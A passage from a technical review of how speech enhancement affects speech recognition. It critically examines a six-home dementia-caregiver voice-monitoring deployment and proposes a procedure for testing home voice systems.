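Cleaning raised the error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition, including the four without added noise. The median increase was 3.3 points. Chondhekar and colleagues offer two explanations. The recognisers may have already learned from varied training audio to handle noise, so cleaning removed faint cues they could use. Or cleaning may have added artefacts, such as smeared or broken-up sounds, that never occur in natural speech. The masking example fits the first explanation, since the multiplier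 weakened the "f" along with the noise.

Two of the three background levels, 30 and 50 dB, were so quiet that enhancement had almost nothing to improve. The study also used only one enhancement network and no reverberation.

A newer network, SAM-Audio, did no better in Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026), *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR*. This general model for extracting one sound from a mixture brought 72% of the English test recordings closer to the clean originals. But it raised Whisper base's word error rate on the English recordings from 10.5% to 21.7%, and Whisper large-v3's on Bengali travel videos from 65.8% to 77.4%. Every other model tested also got worse. Two of the five Whisper models had error rates above 100% on the English recordings even without cleaning, which suggests a fault in the set-up. The sizes of these increases are therefore less reliable than their direction.

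### How much enhancement to apply

Huo, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Where Speech Enhancement Hurts Recognition*, give the clearest evidence that both sides of the dispute are partly right. They ran six enhancement systems on English sentences in recorded noise, at SNRs from 17.5 down to −7.5 dB. All six improved three standard measures of sound quality and intelligibility, but only one lowered Whisper large-v3's average error rate, from 6.54% to 6.05%. MetricGAN+ raised it to 10.59%, so that network probably caused part of the harm in the medical study.

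Huo and colleagues then varied the strength of the enhancement without retraining anything. They raised each multiplier A in the mask to a power α between 0 and 1:

new multiplier = A^α

The mask has no effect at α = 0 and its full effect at α = 1. With α = 0.25, a mask that would have cut the "f" by 7 dB cuts it by less than 2 dB. The table shows word error rates in percent for one enhancement network, FRCRN, with the best α in brackets.

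| Test speech | Recogniser | No enhancement | Best strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | wav2vec 2.0 | 17.1 | 10.2 (0.85) | 10.4 |
| Noisy | Whisper large-v3 | 6.4 | 5.6 (0.25) | 6.5 |
| Noisy and reverberant | wav2vec 2.0 | 56.5 | 51.6 (0.70) | 51.7 |
| Noisy and reverberant | Whisper large-v3 | 24.0 | 24.0 (0.10) | 25.8 |

The version of wav2vec 2.0 in this test learned to transcribe from audiobooks, so cleaned speech is closer to its training data than noisy speech is. Whisper's training data already included noisy recordings, and only light enhancement helped it. Enhancement did not help Whisper at all on the noisy, reverberant speech, which most resembles speech in a home. Huo and colleagues also varied how much the enhancement network changed the phase of the sound (the timing of its waves), but this brought no consistent benefit.

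Mixing some of the original recording back in has a similar effect to lowering α. *Lightweight Front-end Enhancement for Robust ASR via Frame Resampling and Sub-Band Pruning* (2025) gives the formula:

mixture = ω · noisy + (1 − ω) · enhanced

With ω at 0.5, a multiplier of 0.45 becomes about 0.72. Developers have to tune ω, like α, for each recogniser and kind of recording.

Modern speech recognisers use context and tolerate noise so well that their error rates can reveal little about the sound itself. Still, in a listening experiment reported in *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026), they matched people's transcription errors on enhanced speech better than simpler recognisers did.

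### When enhancement helps

The case for enhancement is strongest when a device has several microphones. A second microphone adds information about what the talker said, whereas processing a single recording can add only general knowledge of how speech sounds. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 systems that nine teams entered in two competitions for transcribing dinner parties, interviews and meetings from distant microphones. Every team relied heavily on guided source separation, which picks out each voice across the microphones using an estimate of who spoke when. The review concludes that neural methods could not yet handle such varied recordings reliably. Overlapping talkers were a large part of the difficulty, so the result applies less directly to one person speaking over a running tap.

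Enhancement also works better when developers design it around the recogniser. In *Joint Enhancement and Classification using Coupled Diffusion Models of Signals and Logits* (2026), a network removes noise in many small steps, guided by the tentative output of Whisper base. This lowered word error rates compared with enhancing the sound alone. *Purification Before Fusion* (2026) trains its enhancement partly on whether the cleaned speech produces the right features inside a recognition network. This improved recognition in babble at −5 dB, in a system that also used video of the talker. The quality of the enhancement also matters. In *Frontend Token Enhancement for Token-Based Speech Recognition* (2026), one network placed before a recogniser that converts speech into a sequence of codes sometimes raised errors, while a stronger one consistently lowered them. Developers can also train the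 recogniser on sound that has passed through the front end, as Sonos does.

There is less evidence on very noisy speech. Chondhekar and colleagues did not test below 0 dB and warn that their result may not hold there. Within the range they tested, however, removing background noise did more harm as the noise got louder. It added 3 points to Whisper's error rate at 50 dB and 17 points at 10 dB. Huo and colleagues tested speech down to −7.5 dB but report only averages over all noise levels, so their results do not show whether the harm continues below 0 dB.

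SAM-Audio also made Whisper tiny and base worse, even though small recognisers should have more to gain from enhancement because noise hurts them more. A model's training data seems to matter more than its size. Retraining is an alternative to enhancement, though it can reduce accuracy on clean speech. In *ASR Under Noise* (2025), training Whisper tiny on noisy speech lowered its error rate on Javanese at 0 dB from 101% to 91% but raised it on clean speech from 60% to 65%.

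A developer therefore has to test the whole chain, and Huo and colleagues recommend repeating the test whenever the enhancement, the recogniser or the setting changes. Some developers may be using enhancement without choosing to because, as Chondhekar and colleagues note, operating systems often apply noise suppression by default before an application receives the sound.

The best strength also varies from sentence to sentence. When Huo and colleagues used the correct transcripts to pick the best α for each sentence, Whisper's error rate fell from 5.57% to 3.74%. A device in a home has no correct transcript, so it would have to predict the best strength from the sound alone.

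## A test in six homes

Researchers seldom check whether a voice model that copes with simulated distortion still works in a home. One obstacle is the scarcity of public datasets from real homes, which *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (2026), a study of acoustic monitoring in assisted living, attributes to privacy concerns, the cost of labelling and the differences between homes. The 2022 deployment by Gao and colleagues, which monitored anger in families living with dementia, is unusual because the team scored its models before and after installation.

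### The system and the hypothesis

The system ran for four months in each of six homes, where a person with dementia lived with a relative who cared for them. *Recruitment Challenges and Strategies in a Technology-Based Intervention for Dementia Caregivers* (Ko, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists the equipment as a laptop, a microphone, a router and a smartphone. Three of the system's four stages used ready-made models. Google's transcription service detected speech, and the system discarded any five-second clip for which the service returned no words. WavLM, a speech model from Microsoft, identified the speaker, and a model from SpeechBrain, an open-source toolkit, was used to detect anger. The team built the remaining stage, a conflict detector, itself.

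When the system detected anger or conflict, it sent the caregiver's phone a suggestion, such as a breathing exercise.

Gao and colleagues wanted to show that testing before installation can predict success afterwards, and they word this hypothesis in two ways. The first is that a model will work in the home if it passes a test containing the expected distortions. A model that passed and then did badly would count against this. The second is that a model will work in the home only if it passes such a test. A model that failed and then worked would count against that.

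### The tests before installation

To test speech detection, the team recorded one person talking beside a microphone for five minutes, with long deliberate pauses, and cut the recording into 60 clips. They made three distorted copies of each clip. One was up to 12 dB weaker with household noise added, one had artificial reverberation, and one had all three distortions. The noise came from 11 kinds of household sound, such as cupboards, dishes and a running tap. Google's service classified 230 of the 240 clips correctly (95.8%).

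For speaker identification, two people each supplied 28 clips, and the team made one distorted copy of each, adding television sound and household noise. WavLM had F1 scores of 85.7% and 92.8% for the two voices. A simpler convolutional network scored 79.3% and 71.2%, and the team rejected it.

For emotion detection, the team compared published accuracies on different collections of emotional speech instead of running a new test. It picked SpeechBrain's model, which had the highest accuracy, at 78.7%. The others ranged from 41.2% to 74.0%. Gao and colleagues argued that the recordings used to measure SpeechBrain's accuracy already contained all three distortions, because the room had furniture, the speakers were not right beside the microphone, and nobody seemed to have removed the background noise.

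No ready-made model could detect conflict from sound alone, so the team trained one on 3,072 clips of 19 couples, recorded in homes, with household noise added. The model had an F1 score of 93.1% on another 1,009 clips from the same collection.

### The scores in the homes

After installation, people listened to samples of clips from each home and labelled them. The table shows how well the chosen models matched those labels, as percent accuracy for speech detection and percent F1 for the other stages.

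| Stage | Before | Home 1 | Home 2 | Home 3 | Home 4 | Home 5 | Home 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech detection | 95.8 | 100 | 100 | 94.0 | 95.0 | 100 | 98.0 |
| Speaker, caregiver | 85.7 and 92.8 | 94.5 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 93.1 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| Speaker, patient | (same test) | 94.6 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 94.6 | 91.6 | 98.3 |
| Emotion | 78.7 (accuracy) | 88.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 | 92.9 | 85.3 | 97.4 |
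| Conflict | 93.1 | 63.4 | 65.9 | 70.7 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 90.1 |

The first three stages performed well in every home. The lowest speaker-identification score for a caregiver is 93.1% in the paper's text but 89.2% in its table.

The team also ran two of the rejected models on the labelled clips. The convolutional network scored between 44.3% and 83.6% on caregivers in the five homes with a result. On patients in those homes, it scored between 74.2% and 79.5%, except in home 6, where it scored 97.0%, almost as high as WavLM. VGG, an emotion model with a published accuracy of 43.0%, scored between 44.6% and 65.4%.

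The conflict detector did worse in every home than in its test, by 3 points in home 6 and by 30 in home 1. It had passed a test with the expected distortions, so its worse results in the homes are evidence against the first version of the hypothesis.

### The three weak homes

Gao and colleagues asked the families in homes 1 to 3 what had happened. The family in home 1 had moved the equipment to a hallway, far from where they usually talked. Home 2 had builders at work. The caregiver in home 3 always spoke very quietly, almost inaudibly. These are all ordinary distortions, but in forms that the team had not tested.

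In the hallway, the problems are distance and reverberation. The conflict detector learned about both only from the couples' recordings, and the team does not report how far the couples were from their microphones, so the limit of the tested range is unknown. The walls between the talker and the microphone also block the direct sound, so most of what arrives is reflected.

Builders add background noise unlike any of the 11 household sounds. Drills and saws can be much louder than dishes and can run for hours.

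The problem with the quiet caregiver is low speech level. The team tested speech detection and speaker identification with simulated cuts in level of up to 12 dB. At the smart speaker in the example room, speech normally arrives 15 dB above the household noise, so a 12 dB cut would still leave it 3 dB above. The test would therefore not cover a voice 20 dB softer than usual, which would be 5 dB below the noise.

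These explanations are plausible, but they don't account for why the emotion model was hardly affected when it received the same clips as the conflict model. The emotion model's average F1 score was 89% in homes 1 to 3 and 92% in the others, while the conflict model's was 67% and 86%. WavLM also identified the nearly inaudible caregiver in home 3 with an F1 score of 95.7%, its second-best result for any caregiver. If the sound was bad enough to impair conflict detection this much, it should have harmed the other models too.

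Perhaps a model can detect anger from one voice but needs both sides of a quarrel to detect conflict. According to earlier research that Gao and colleagues cite, overlapping speech is one of the main signs of conflict, and it would be hard to detect if one person were barely audible. The team did not test this idea or any of the three explanations. It could have added drilling noise to clips from a good home, or lowered the caregiver's voice in them, and run the detector again.

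The team also explained the scores only after seeing them. It reports what went wrong in the three weak homes but not whether anything similar happened in the three better ones. The procedure may also have changed between the two groups, because their labelled samples for other stages differ. For speaker identification, the team labelled 28 clips from each of homes 1 to 3 and 80 to 100 from each of the others.

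Research on another kind of home recording gives reason to be cautious about such explanations. In *Fifteen Years of Child-Centered Long-Form Recordings*, Peurey, Lavechin and colleagues (2025) review studies that use recorders worn by children all day. They expected software that labels voices to do worse in villages, where animals and large families make more noise, than in cities, but found no significant difference. In a laboratory test, two cheap recorders that looked identical gave F scores of 45% and 68%, a bigger gap than most of those between the six homes.

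### Weaknesses in the comparison

The tests before installation were small. The 240 clips for speech detection were four versions of 60 clips from one talker, so they contain much less information than 240 independent clips would. Even with independent clips, the measured accuracy of 95.8% would have a margin of error from about 92% to 98%. One voice also cannot represent the people the system was meant for. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, 83 older adults read commands to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Whisper's word error rate was about 14 percentage points higher for people with dementia than for people without cognitive impairment.

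The team rejected five other speech detectors based on published results for Aurora-2, without running them on its own clips. Aurora-2 is a collection of spoken digits mixed with sounds such as street traffic, trains and restaurants at SNRs down to −5 dB. It has no household sounds or simulated rooms. The figures that Gao and colleagues call accuracy are also misleading, because they equal 100% minus two error rates from *rVAD* (2019): the share of speech a detector misses and the share of non-speech it marks as speech. On that scale, a detector that labels everything as speech scores zero. Ordinary accuracy, the share of all frames labeled correctly, is much higher.

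| Rejected detector | "Accuracy" in the 2022 paper (%) | Share of frames correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| rVAD | 66.2 | 88.7 |
| VQVAD | 45.7 | 63.4 |
| DSR AFE | 40.1 | 83.5 |
| Sohn and colleagues' method | 31.2 | 73.6 |
| Kaldi | 11.7 | 75.8 |

Ordinary accuracy overstates how well some of these detectors work, because about 73% of the frames contained speech. The team compared the best detector's score of 66.2% with 95.8% for Google's service. The two scores used different scales and different recordings, and Google's was for five-second clips instead of frames of a few milliseconds. Google's service may well be better, but this comparison cannot show that, and the team never ran the rejected detectors in the homes.

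For speaker identification, the team scored WavLM only on clips that it had already assigned to the caregiver or the patient, so speech that it wrongly discarded never counted. Suppose 100 clips contain the caregiver's voice, and the model discards 40 of them. It labels 57 of the rest correctly, assigns 3 to the patient, and labels 3 of the patient's clips as the caregiver's. On the accepted clips, precision, recall and the F1 score are all 95%. Counting the discarded clips lowers recall to 57% and the F1 score to 71%. Scoring only the clips that WavLM accepted was also unfair to the convolutional network, which got no credit for clips that WavLM had missed.

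The emotion scores also depend on how the team sampled the clips. The team took the clips that the system had flagged as anger and added about as many that it had not flagged. Suppose 90 of 100 flagged clips and 10 of 100 unflagged clips are really angry. Precision and recall in the sample are both 90%. But if the system flags only 2% of all clips, it flags 20 of every 1,000, of which 18 are angry, and misses 98 angry clips among the other 980. Recall is then only 16%, and the F1 score is 26%. The true figures for the six homes could be far better than in this example, but nobody can calculate them without knowing what share of clips the system flagged.

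The labels describe how a voice sounds, which may differ from what the person feels. The team first planned to check the system against the caregivers' own reports by phone, but the reports did not always match the system's output. Five trained listeners then labelled the clips, and in some cases they also disagreed with the caregivers. Gao and colleagues conclude that people are often poor judges of their own emotions. Another explanation is that a person can be angry without sounding angry, and both the listeners and the model had only the voice to judge from.

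High scores on anger are also surprising given other results from homes. On the smartphone recordings by Tuttösí and colleagues, the best emotion classifier averaged 32.2% across seven emotions. Part of the difference is that telling seven emotions apart is harder than telling anger from everything else.

The conflict detector's 93.1% before installation is doubtful because Gao and colleagues do not say whether the same couples appeared in both training and testing. If they did, the model could have learned to recognise particular voices. *Beyond Accuracy* (Baah-Mensah and Owusu, 2026) measured this effect on emotion classifiers by scoring them first with a random split and then on speakers absent from the training data. Across 21 pairs of model and dataset, the published scores fell by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points. On that scale, the conflict detector's losses of 3 to 30 points would be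 unremarkable even in homes with no distortion.

The chosen speaker and emotion models outscored the rejected ones in all 17 comparisons within the homes. This is the best evidence for testing before installation, but weak evidence for testing with distorted sound. WavLM is a large model trained on a lot of speech, so a clean test would probably also have ranked it above a small convolutional network. The team chose the emotion model without testing it on distorted sound, and it did as well in the homes as the models they had tested that way. To show that distortion improves the test, the team would have needed to find models that clean and distorted tests ranked differently, then check which ranking held in the homes.

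### Other voice systems in homes

The six families were a narrow sample. The wider project contacted 201 caregivers and enrolled 11, and 30 of those who declined gave privacy as a reason. The households averaged 2.3 people. *ELLA* (Antony, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested a talking robot in busier homes, where it told stories to ten children aged four to six for eight days. Recognition errors were especially common when there was background noise or other people were talking. The robot sometimes said goodbye when a child had asked for another story, or told a child that a correct answer was wrong.

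To suit the robot, some families moved it from the living room to a bedroom, hushed siblings or sent them to play elsewhere. Children learned to speak more slowly and loudly. Moving a device can therefore help as well as harm. Ko and colleagues let the dementia caregivers choose where to put the microphone, as long as it was in a room where they often talked with the patient, but the one in home 1 still ended up in a hallway.

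People also adapt over longer periods. *Interacting with Alexa* (Senette, 2026) followed an Italian adult with Down syndrome who used a smart speaker at home for nine months. The share of commands the user had to repeat fell from about 20% to under 10%. Some of this improvement may have come from the user avoiding commands that failed, so the drop does not prove that the device recognised speech better. Alexa sometimes missed "Alexa, stop" while playing loud music, an echo problem that none of the Virginia team's tests covered. "Stop" was also not part of the user's everyday Italian vocabulary, and equivalents of "basta" often worked instead.

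Speech recognition software used by professionals in homes also makes errors, but not only because of the sound. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems in Home Healthcare Settings*, Yu, Vergez and colleagues (2025) used Amazon's transcription service on recordings of patients. The word error rate was 26% for clinicians' home visits and 19% for phone calls with researchers, although staff rated the audio quality as similar. Visits contained a larger share of short utterances of four to eight words, on which the error rate was 39%. If these were equally hard in both settings, their larger share would explain only two or three points of the seven-point difference. In *Using voice recognition and machine learning techniques for detecting patient‐reported outcomes*, a study of palliative care visits in Japan, recognition rates were 55% to 82%, and models for detecting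 symptoms from the conversations had F1 scores below 50%.

### How to test a home voice system

A better procedure would take measurements in the homes before setting the range of the test. A tester can ask people to say a sentence in their usual voice and their softest voice from every place where they normally talk, with the device in each place they might put it. The test range should extend past the worst values found, because people move devices and building work can make conditions worse.

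| Factor | What to record in the homes | How to vary it in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Speech level | Usual and softest voices at each distance | Steps of 6 dB, down to 12 dB below the softest voice |
| Reverberation | An impulse response from each place to the device, with doors open and closed | One response at a time, without noise |
| Noise | Each common sound and the loudest occasional one | One sound at a time, from 20 dB SNR down to −5 dB |
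| Other speech | Television and visitors at their usual volume | The same steps as for noise |

Varying one factor at a time shows which factor makes a model fail and at what level. The 2022 test drew level cuts at random and always combined them with noise, and the team reports only the total of ten errors, so readers can't tell which distortion caused them. FFASR reports its SNR bands separately for this reason, and Ivry and colleagues compare an original recording with a single altered copy. A final set of clips should combine the factors, because noise and reverberation can each hide the cue that the other leaves intact. The developer should run every candidate model, including those they expect to reject, on the same clips of speech from people like the intended users.

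After installation, someone has to label real clips, including those that each stage discarded. A random sample of 100 five-second clips lasts just over eight minutes and measures an accuracy near 90% to within about 6 points. With 400 clips, the margin falls to about 3 points. For rare events, the tester should sample flagged and unflagged clips separately and weight each group by its share of all clips. If one clip in 200 is angry, for example, a random sample of 100 will usually contain none. In the emotion example, separate sampling would have produced the true 26% instead of 90%.

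Households have to agree to this, because the labellers hear what people say at home. Gao and colleagues describe a promise to record only prosody (the tone and rhythm of speech), but they also describe labellers listening to saved clips. They don't explain how the two are consistent.

Labelling once is not enough if the home changes later. Software can estimate speech level, SNR and C50 from the recordings and send an alert when they change. Peurey and colleagues found that automatic estimates of C50 and SNR correlated with how often software correctly detected adult voices. Such an alert might have revealed the move to the hallway within a day, instead of after the scoring. The Virginia system had a program that restarted crashed components and emailed the developers, but that program checked only that the software was running. In one home the patient unplugged the equipment because he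 feared it was listening outside the agreed hours.

Companies with many users can also count how often users correct the device. *MiCU* (2026) describes a language model that interprets commands for Xiaomi's smart home service, which receives about 1.7 million requests a day. In a one-week trial on half the traffic, users corrected 2.59% of commands, compared with 4.16% under the older rule-based system. The developers also checked a sample of logged commands by hand. Correction rates are easy to collect, but they leave out requests the device never detected, which is usually what happens when a voice is too quiet or too far away.
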